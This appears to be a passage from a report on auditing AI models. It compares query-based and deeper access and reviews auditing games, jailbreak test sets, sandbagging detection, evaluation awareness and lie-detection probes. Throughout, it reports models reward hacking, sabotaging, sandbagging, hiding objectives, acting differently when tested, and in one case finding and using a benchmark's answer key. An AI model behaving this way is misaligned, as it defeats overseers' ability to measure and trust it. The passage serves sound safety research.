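Other black boxes are much easier to search. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra audit 32 small models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. Each model takes 25 facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure, and returns a risk estimate. Liu and Yang had planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as underestimating the risk for a group of patients. Astra saw only the models' predictions, yet it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written specifically for these kinds of flaws found all 24.

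Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. It reported 1,089 problems that a program could check, and 60% of them failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real features of the model that were too small to count, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model.

The search worked well partly because the models are simple. A formula with 42 terms reproduces about 96% of the variation in their predictions, so testers can learn a lot about how a model treats all patients by testing some of them. They can infer much less about a chatbot's reply to one prompt from its reply to another. Casper and colleagues' point about the number of inputs therefore seems right for chatbots, but not for every black box.

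### Fixed test sets

A fixed test set often consists of prompts that have caused trouble before. The auditor can run the same prompts on every new version of a model and compare the results. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) with a fixed set that other AI models had written to defeat earlier GPT models.

The attacks in the set were aimed at those earlier models, which may explain part of Astra's advantage over them. A good score is weak evidence that Astra would resist an attack designed for it. To address a related problem, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training.

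Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows about the tests can change a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor can reduce this risk by keeping some prompts private.

Fixed test sets may also be a poor measure of how common a failure is. OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks around difficult cases that its existing models didn't yet handle ideally, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

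OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests without the extra safeguards that protect the public product, so the results describe the model alone. An auditor with an ordinary account can't remove those safeguards. If the chatbot refuses to write a scam message, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request, and so can't predict what would happen if the company changed the filter.

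SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how much filters can hide. With the outer filters off, an early version complied with nearly every request for help evading DNA screening. SecureBio found this just by sending prompts and reading replies. Casper and colleagues are right that filters obscure the model, but a developer can solve much of the problem without sharing the weights, by letting auditors query an unfiltered version.

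### Writing probes by hand

A human auditor can react to the chatbot's replies. If it refuses to write a message posing as a bank's help desk, the auditor might ask for an example to use in fraud-awareness training, and then ask for a more convincing one. The auditor can find failures this way that no fixed set of prompts would reveal, but will miss anything they don't think to try.

Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. OpenAI also tested Astra against automated attackers that adjust their approach over several turns, and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt. If each attempt on the chatbot has an independent 1% chance of success, the chatbot's chance of withstanding 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An attacker who learns from each refusal would probably succeed more often.

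Prompt wording can change the results even when nobody is attacking. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI's scores for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, differed by 24 percentage points between prompts phrased as questions and prompts phrased in other ways. Two careful auditors could therefore publish very different sycophancy rates for the same chatbot.

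### Automated search and agent-run scenarios

A program can try far more prompts than a person can. A simple one needs only the model's outputs. It sends a batch of prompts, scores the replies for harm, writes many variations of the prompts that drew the most harmful replies, and repeats the process.

Automated search works best when some prompts come close to causing a failure. If the chatbot almost complies with one request for a scam message, the search program can build on that prompt. But if the chatbot misbehaves only when the user mentions a particular employer, every prompt that doesn't mention that employer may score zero, leaving the program no way to tell which prompts to build on.

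Automated auditors such as Petri use an AI agent to generate whole scenarios from a person's short description, called a seed instruction. Searching through these scenarios can reveal behaviour that appears only during a long task, but the search still depends on the seed instructions and the scenarios the agent generates.

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how much the results change with the information given to the agent. They used Petri to look for three kinds of bad behaviour in coding agents, including reward hacking, which in this study meant using an unintended workaround on an impossible programming task. AI judges scored each conversation from 1 to 10, and most set-ups had 20 conversations.

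In one pairing of auditor and audited model, the average reward-hacking score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read transcripts of the model's work on a related benchmark. Most of this increase remained when the auditor saw only the abstract of the benchmark's paper. In another pairing, giving the auditor a real codebase to draw on lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3.

Each comparison used the same audited model, so the differences came from the search. This supports Casper and colleagues' point that results depend on how auditors design their inputs. A low score could mean that the model behaves well or that the auditing agent tested poor ideas. Auditors can't simply copy the highest-scoring set-up, because the transcripts had no such effect when Slater and colleagues framed reward hacking differently, and neither resource consistently changed the scores for the other two behaviours.

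### Looking for a planted behaviour

Search methods are hard to judge on an ordinary model because nobody knows which failures they missed. Researchers therefore use auditing games, in which they plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing game, published by Marks and colleagues in 2025, in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. The team that failed had only API access, so it could send prompts and read replies, while the other three also had the model's weights and training data. This result favours deeper access, but it rests on one team's failure and doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered.

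AI agents have since played the same game. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in only 13% of runs, even though it had tools for inspecting the model's internals. It tended to stick to its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

#### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues also used an AI agent, which let them repeat the game thousands of times. Their benchmark has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Asking a model about its hidden behaviour rarely reveals it. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses at the behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them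 was right.

Some of the tools used a helper model that wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results to the agent.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
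| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three tools without a helper model | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri's standard scenarios | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools were all black-box. They helped little without the helper model, partly because the agent often failed to use them. The agent never used the unaided text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The improvement therefore came from a broader search with the same access.

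One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only praise while treating everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through chat, and no white-box tool helped. When the helper model made the audited model write users' messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

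White-box tools helped in some cases. On one group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On one model whose hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws regulating AI, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs through chat and in 8 of 16 with a tool that translates activations into readable concepts. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools that used a helper model.

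These results are good evidence that auditors should improve their prompting before assuming they need the weights. They are weaker evidence about audits of public chatbots, because chatbot websites generally don't let users write the start of a reply or bypass the chat format. Counting one correct guess out of ten as a success is also generous, because a real auditor would have to investigate the other nine. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

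#### False alarms and lost evidence

An auditor can also find problems that aren't there. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team had to work out which of five models were sandbagging, or concealing their abilities. The team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using detectors based on the models' activations. It identified one of the two sandbaggers but missed the other, and it wrongly flagged the three other models, mostly because harmless quirks made them look suspicious.

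In a second phase, with 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses. An earlier trial with simpler models went better, with black-box methods missing only one sandbagger.

The people who built the models for the main game were trying to fool the team, so the result is most relevant to a dishonest developer. Taylor and colleagues also caution that one team and ten models are too few to estimate how often detection works.

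Auditors did much better against models that did not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing process on three models that sabotaged the company's work and two that did not. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 seed instructions. A human auditor then had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly.

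The automated report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the averages and the overall summary obscured this evidence because even the benign models sometimes behaved erratically. The human auditor found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The chatbot's auditor therefore has a good reason to read the worst conversations before relying on an average.

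### When a model recognises the test

The searches above can also all go wrong because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an incident from early 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it.

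Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *EvalDetectBench* by asking 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. A score of 0.89 means that the model has an 89% chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest, so later models may well do better.

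The wording of the question affects this measurement too. On two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never identified transcripts as tests when asked about the motivation behind the conversation, but it identified the same transcripts as tests more than 89% of the time when asked where the conversation came from. Li and colleagues therefore chose the best questions for each model separately. They treat the results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, and don't measure whether models act on what they notice.

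Other researchers look for signs that a model recognizes a test while it works. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of this recognition in about 26% of problems from a programming benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. These figures come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure how often models recognize a test without saying so. But Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always say when it recognizes one. An auditor who reads only the final replies may see even less, because models often mention tests only in their private reasoning.

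### Does recognition change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed on whether a model's reasoning about being tested changes its behavior. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and fewer when researchers introduced such reasoning. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on how they behave.

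Another approach is to make the test more realistic and see whether behaviour gets worse. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an AI judge pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was real. The audit passed as real in 4.6% of pairs. This rose to 32.8% after they gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and code to work with. If the judge couldn't tell the difference, the audit would pass as real in about 50% of pairs.

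The audited model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't reward hack significantly more or less often in the realistic tests. That is mildly reassuring, but the judge could still usually spot the audit, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in.

Realism was also hardest to achieve in dangerous scenarios, where it probably matters most. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the share of audits that passed as real stayed near zero when real resources were added, rose to 15.0% when the scenario was rewritten, and reached 19.3% with both changes. The judge even rated real conversations about harmful subjects as less realistic than ordinary ones. A scenario dangerous enough to be worth testing may look like a test because of its content.

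### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that the chatbot recognises a share *r* of the auditor's test runs and always behaves well in those. In the others it fails with probability *q*. If the auditor sees no failures in *n* runs, only about (1 − *r*)*n* of them provide any evidence about *q*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate, 3/*n* for independent trials, becomes

*q* ≈ 3 / ((1 − *r*)*n*)

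After 300 clean runs, the bound is 1% if the chatbot recognises none of them, 2% if it recognises half, and 10% if it recognises 90%. If it recognises them all, there is no bound. Recognition is unlikely to be random. If the chatbot recognises mostly the dangerous scenarios, the remaining runs will be the mild ones, and the bound will be too optimistic about the failures that matter most.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour under test minus its rate in real use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 5% + 20% = 25%, above the limit.

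An auditor can't tell from an average score whether a chatbot behaves better when a prompt looks like a test. Suppose half of the auditor's prompts look like tests and half look real. A chatbot that behaves well on every test-like prompt and on none of the realistic ones scores 50%, as does a chatbot that behaves well half the time on both. To distinguish the two chatbots, the auditor needs realistic prompts and has to report their results separately from those of the test-like prompts.

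The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is an example. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a very difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the test was probably easy to recognise and that in about half of the runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. A failure rate of zero would still be a big improvement on 48% if Astra had no idea that the other runs were tests, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that it may have recognised tests more often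 than it mentioned them, because it puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessors did.

Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment." OpenAI revised its system card six days after publishing it to say that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

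If the chatbot writes a convincing scam message during a test, the auditor knows it can write one, but should be more careful about estimating how often it would do so in real use. Li and colleagues point out that a model might also behave worse in a test if it recognises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

### Why a short list of threats limits lucky finds

Auditors find much more when they know what they are looking for. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that had to discover a hidden objective for itself succeeded in 13% of runs. Another agent, which built tests for a behaviour that researchers had specified, distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The tasks aren't strictly comparable, since guessing works far better on a yes-or-no question than on an open one, but the gap is still large. Lamerton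 and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that auditors limited to queries detected nothing until they knew whom the hidden behaviour served, and little even then. The human auditor who caught Anthropic's three saboteurs also knew that the threat was sabotage.

An audit of four threat models is therefore likely to find problems mainly in those four areas. Most of its prompts will be about them, and its graders will look for the harms named in the pass criteria. In the hiring test, for example, a program reads the chatbot's score for each CV. If the chatbot also invented a criminal record for one applicant in the text below the score, the program would ignore it, though a person reading the reply would probably notice.

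A list can even draw attention away from other problems. Petri's standard seed instructions in AuditBench mostly described opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. When the agent could read Petri's transcripts, it spotted models that defer to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but it found models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 through chat alone. When it read Petri's summaries, it sent only about a third as many probes of its own, and in half of those runs it used them to follow up ideas from Petri's summaries.

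An auditor can look for unexpected behaviours without adding another full threat model. Treutlein and colleagues had Petri score each transcript for any bizarre behaviour, and the human auditor found many of the incriminating examples by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The chatbot's auditor could do the same, and set aside part of the budget for ordinary conversations on subjects outside the list. This should catch behaviours that appear often in everyday use, as the concern for animal welfare did, but will probably miss those that appear only under conditions nobody thought to test.

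## Deciding whether to ask for more queries or more access

An auditor who is unsure of a result can run more queries or ask the developer for deeper access. Queries cost money, while access usually takes negotiation and comes with conditions. The auditing games in the previous section suggest that better prompting can work better than examining the model's internals, but they don't show how many extra queries can substitute for a given amount of access. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this.

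### How to measure what access is worth

Their method has seven steps:

1. Choose an audit task, such as deciding whether a chatbot's reply is a lie.
2. Choose a score for how well the auditor does it, such as AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.
3. Build a probe, a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can see and gives a verdict. It learns from examples with known answers.
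4. Choose the resources to vary. Goyal and colleagues use access to the model, data (the number of queries) and compute (the size of the probe).
5. Train and score a probe at every combination of the three.
6. Try several probe designs at each combination and keep the best score, so that a poor design doesn't look like a lack of resources.
7. Connect the combinations that give the same score.

*P*(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*) is the best score with access level *ℓ*, *n* queries and a probe of *p* parameters. The last step is to draw the curves along which *P* is constant. If a curve runs from little access and many queries to deep access and few queries, the auditor can substitute one resource for the other, and Goyal and colleagues call the two fungible. If *P* stays the same however large *n* becomes, extra queries can't make up for missing access.

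A researcher has to run this procedure beforehand, on models they can fully inspect and for which they already know the right answers, because an auditor couldn't run it on a closed chatbot. The scores are only lower bounds, since someone might invent a better probe.

Goyal and colleagues applied the method to three tasks. In each, they first gave the probe only the model's output, then added the numerical scores or probabilities behind that output, and finally added the model's hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its computation), starting with the layer nearest the output.

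### Fairness gaps: ask for queries

The fairness task used 1,650 small trained classifiers, each of which takes five numbers about an imaginary person and answers yes or no. One of the numbers records which of two groups the person belongs to. The probe had to estimate the fairness gap, the difference between the two groups' average predictions, using between 4 and 100 queries.

With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because the gap being estimated is a difference between two averages of the outputs. The auditor can estimate it from outputs alone, and the difficulty is collecting enough of them.

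The same reasoning applies to the chatbot's hiring test. If the auditor collects *m* independent replies for each sex, and the chatbot selects a share *s* of each, the standard error of the measured gap is

√(2*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*)

With *s* = 0.4, this is about 10 percentage points for 50 replies per sex and 1 point for 5,000. A real gap of six points would be hard to distinguish from noise in the smaller sample but clear in the larger one. At a cent per reply, the larger sample costs $100, so there is little reason to negotiate for access to the model's activations.

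### Swapped answers: ask for access

An auditor also has to trust that the replies are genuine. A dishonest developer could hide an embarrassing answer by returning the model's answer to a different input. To see whether an auditor could catch this, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more small classifiers. For each query, they substituted a similar input that drew the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They then tested whether the probe could distinguish the real responses from the swapped ones.

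With only the yes-or-no predictions, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 for every amount of data and compute, because a yes or no alone reveals nothing about the input that produced it. On average across these amounts, adding the raw score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer, which is nearest the input, added another 0.05. The average with all of this access was only about 0.69, but it includes probes that learned from a single query per classifier. Extra queries stopped helping much after about 100.

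How much access the auditor needs depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a trial version of their experiment, Goyal and colleagues replaced an input with the nearest one that had the opposite answer, without considering the classifier's confidence. The classifiers were usually unsure about those replacements, so an auditor could detect nearly every swap from the raw score alone. A more devious developer might also invent the internal values. Goyal and colleagues think that is harder than changing an answer, but an auditor would need a more advanced probe and many samples to detect it.

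If a chatbot is already public, the auditor can run a simpler check without special access by sending the same prompts from an ordinary account that the company doesn't know about and comparing the two sets of replies. This won't work before release, when every query has to go through the developer.

### Lies: a little access goes a long way

The lie-detection task used open-weight versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether simple statements were true, and were sometimes instructed to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

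The table gives the average AUROC across the four models, using the largest probes.

| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

One hidden layer with 100 transcripts (0.92) did slightly better than 3,000 transcripts with no hidden layers (0.90), and one hidden layer with 3,000 transcripts did better still (0.98). Deeper layers added little. An auditor who wants to detect this sort of lie should therefore ask for access to one layer, which is a much smaller request than asking for the whole model.

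The benefit of word probabilities is easier to compare with that of more data. A probe given the probabilities scored about 0.85 with 560 transcripts, while a probe given only text needed 1,800 to do as well. In this range, adding the probabilities helped about as much as tripling the number of transcripts.

However, the number of extra queries needed to make up for less access varies a lot between models. On Qwen, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer scored 0.98, while 3,000 transcripts without any scored only 0.88. On Mistral, the larger set without hidden layers scored higher, at 0.88 compared with 0.85. Goyal and colleagues warn that an access requirement based on one model may be wrong for another.

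The experiment may also understate the benefit of more data. Each model had only about 450 different statements, and each statement appeared in 6 to 12 transcripts. The largest training sets mostly added repeats of the same statements, whereas a real auditor could write new questions.

### Deeper access did not cover new kinds of lie

The lie detectors were much worse at spotting kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, they averaged 0.99 on the original kind and 0.67 on new kinds. In two of the three new situations, a user stated a harmful purpose, and the model either falsely denied knowing an answer or chose a different answer from its usual one. In the third, the model described its own character as the opposite of what it had previously said.

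| New kind of lie | Model | Reply text only | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying knowledge | Llama | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Denying knowledge | Mistral | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Denying knowledge | Qwen | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Choosing a different answer | Llama | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Choosing a different answer | Mistral | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Choosing a different answer | Qwen | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Misdescribing itself | Llama | 0.73 | 0.81 |
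| Misdescribing itself | Gemma | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Detectors with full access scored higher than those with only reply text in every row. But two of the full-access scores were slightly below chance, and in those two cases the detectors did better with word probabilities alone (0.57 for Llama and 0.56 for Mistral) than with hidden layers added. Among probes with access to hidden layers, increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 lowered the average score on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028.

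Goyal and colleagues suspect overfitting. All the lies in the training set followed an instruction to deceive, so a probe could score well by detecting the effects of that instruction instead of dishonesty in general. If it did, more access and more data would only make it better at detecting those effects.

An auditor with full access to the chatbot and a detector that scores 0.99 on one kind of lie might easily report that the chatbot has passed a test for lying, even though the detector could be close to guessing when the chatbot denies knowing something. To cover that case, the auditor needs examples of it with known answers, which means writing another threat model and another test. A detector trained on several kinds of lie might transfer better, but Goyal and colleagues trained theirs on only one.

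### Limits of the experiments

Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers and synthetic data. A classifier with five inputs is a reasonable stand-in for a credit-scoring formula, but not for a chatbot that can write an essay or operate a computer. The exact figures from those tasks are unlikely to apply to such a chatbot, although the arithmetic of averages holds for any system.

Probe size is also a narrow measure of compute. Making the lie detectors 25 times larger improved their average scores by at most 0.035, but auditors usually use compute for other things, such as the longer agent runs that made a large difference in AISI's hacking exercises.

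A more basic limit is that training a detector for scheming or sabotage requires confirmed examples from a model like the one under test. These may not exist for a new model, and planted examples are an imperfect substitute.

Finally, Goyal and colleagues did not vary fine-tuning, access to training data, internal documents, deployment logs or the length of the audit, though auditors often ask for these. They also fixed the queries in advance, so they couldn't follow up a suspicious answer as a human auditor would. They suggest that other researchers could add these resources to the framework, but for now the argument for each is based on what it lets an auditor do.

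### What each kind of access makes possible

Casper and colleagues list the techniques available at each level of access:

| Access | Techniques it adds |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Fixed test sets, attacks written by hand, automated searches based on replies, and attacks developed on another model |
| Grey-box, with word probabilities | Searches guided by how close the model came to giving a bad reply |
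| White-box | Searches guided by gradients, attacks on the model's internal values, study of its internal mechanisms, and fine-tuning |
| Outside-the-box | Checks of training data and methods, use of the developer's code, and tests that fill gaps in the developer's own |

A black-box auditor can get some of the benefit of white-box methods by using gradients to find a successful attack on an open-weight model, then trying the same prompt on the closed one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this method.

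Fine-tuning access is harder to replace with more queries. Safety training can hide an ability without removing it, and fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo much of that training. If the company lets customers fine-tune the chatbot, or might one day release its weights, the auditor needs to know what a modified copy could do, which prompting the ordinary version may not reveal.

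Studying a model's internals could also provide evidence that a failure is absent, which replies alone rarely can. Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier can tell from the chatbot's internals whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative, the chatbot probably isn't using that information. The idea is promising, but the lie detectors are a reason for caution, because a classifier that learned from the wrong examples can miss information that is there.

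Outside-the-box access may improve threat coverage the most. An auditor who reads the developer's internal test reports can see which threats nobody has tested and start there. The developer's documents can also save time. Casper and colleagues note that working out how to fine-tune a model properly can take weeks, and that the developer has already done it.

### Asking for a level of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* groups these requests into three levels, which an auditor could use to start negotiations. The paper matches the levels to the EU Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it.

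| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions, including one without safety training; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Detailed test methods and deployment settings | Large jumps in ability |
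| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients and full access to the filters | Full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | Cases where the decision to release depends on the result |

The lowest level is still black-box access, but it includes the kind of unfiltered model that SecureBio needed for its most important finding. For many tests of dangerous abilities, an unfiltered model is probably the most useful thing to request first.

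The paper treats time as a separate resource. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio had less than that with GPT-6.2 Astra (18 calendar days), and outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. Deep access is of limited use on such short schedules, because an auditor can do little with a model's activations in a few days.

The paper also says that one kind of access does not appear to substitute for another, which seems to contradict Goyal and colleagues. Its main example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, which black-box queries will probably miss even if the auditor has read all the training data. But the paper accepts that word probabilities can partly make up for a short audit, because they give precise estimates from fewer samples. The experiments fit both claims. Word probabilities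 could replace transcripts at a ratio of about one to three, but no number of yes-or-no answers exposed a swap.

### Why developers refuse, and what auditors can offer

Developers worry most about trade secrets and security. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. An auditor who fine-tunes the model or studies its filters will learn how to get around its safeguards, and a leak of those methods would help attackers. An auditor who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry ideas between them.

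Some obstacles to giving auditors more access are legal. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law restricts access to some datasets and that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. Supervising auditors also takes time from staff who may be busy preparing a release.

These concerns are real, but few justify refusing all deeper access. Casper and colleagues describe de facto white-box access, in which the auditor sends instructions to the developer's servers and receives the results. This allows every white-box technique they list except copying the model's parameters, which an auditor rarely needs to do. The developer still has to check what leaves the servers, because some combinations of internal values would let someone reconstruct the parameters.

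A similar approach can protect personal data. The auditor develops a test on mock data and a mock model, and the developer runs the finished test on the real data and model. For example, the auditor could learn how many medical records are in the training data without reading any of them.

For the most sensitive material, auditors can work at the company's offices on monitored computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly uses over 300 inspectors at nuclear sites. Companies considering a merger use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where that information would create a conflict of interest. Auditors can also accept non-disclosure agreements and accounts that expire automatically. Casper and colleagues point out that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than its auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from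 each other.

Technical protection is less mature. Anthropic and AISI have tried a system based on secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of a computer chip, to hide the model from the auditor and the tests from the developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and AISI had tested it only on small systems outside production.

Some safeguards for company secrets can weaken the audit. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) describes talks in which AI companies and evaluators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators as they work. Brundage and colleagues instead want a test environment that the company can't observe, so that it can't learn the tests and prepare for them. The talks also covered a ban on evaluators working at two companies at once, which would protect secrets but leave fewer experts available for each audit. A person with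 knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. In such cases, no safeguard will fully satisfy both sides.

### Auditors inside the company

The talks were about embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work within a company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that frontier AI companies committed to this in September 2026. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

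Embedded evaluators can examine things that queries cannot reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent it runs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends starting with the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' permissions and security controls, and the alignment of the models.

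All three are important, but together they are a small part of the threat surface. Companies will probably give deep access to only a few organisations, and those organisations may never prioritise hiring discrimination or bad medical advice. Thousands of outsiders can test for such harms with ordinary accounts. Goyal and colleagues describe a spectrum from a small group of embedded evaluators with deep access to a large body of more independent auditors with little access. Moving everyone to the first group would deepen the evidence on a few threats but might reduce the number of threats that anyone examines.

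The value of deeper evidence depends partly on the terms of access. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for companies to admit several organisations with different expertise, and for evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had. An auditor who would have to give up the right to publish might do better to run more queries from outside.

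### Matching the request to the question

Before asking for more access, an auditor can check whether more queries are still helping. If the estimate is still changing or its margin of error is too wide, more queries are the obvious choice. If the results have settled but fit two explanations, such as that the model lacks an ability or that it is hiding it, the auditor probably needs a different kind of evidence.

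The table applies this to questions about the chatbot. The safeguards are opening offers, and a developer may reasonably ask for more.

| Audit question | Worth asking for | Likely objection | Safeguard to offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it score men's and women's CVs differently? | More queries and a higher rate limit | Someone could use the replies to train a copy | A cap on queries and a ban on training with the replies |
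| How often does it comply with a rare but dangerous request? | More runs, or word probabilities if each run is expensive | Probabilities reveal details of the architecture | Probabilities for agreed prompts only, with a log of each request |
| What could it do if its safeguards failed? | A version without safety training or filters | Misuse of the unprotected version | Monitored accounts that expire |
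| What could someone do with a modified copy? | Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data | Leaks of methods for removing safeguards | Fine-tuning on the developer's servers, with secure storage of the results |
| Are the replies genuine? | Queries from an undisclosed account, or hidden layers before release | Reverse engineering of the model | A secure environment that neither side controls alone |
| Is it lying? | One hidden layer near the output, and known examples of each kind of lie | Exposure of internal values | Analysis on the developer's servers |
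| Did it learn from private or illegal material? | Searches of the training data | Privacy law and trade secrets | Tests written on mock data, which the developer runs on the real data |
| Does the company monitor its own agents properly? | Logs, documents and staff interviews | Secrets could reach competitors | On-site work by a clean team |
| Which threats has nobody tested? | The developer's internal test reports | Reports may contain hazardous details | Redaction of those details, but not of the list of tests |

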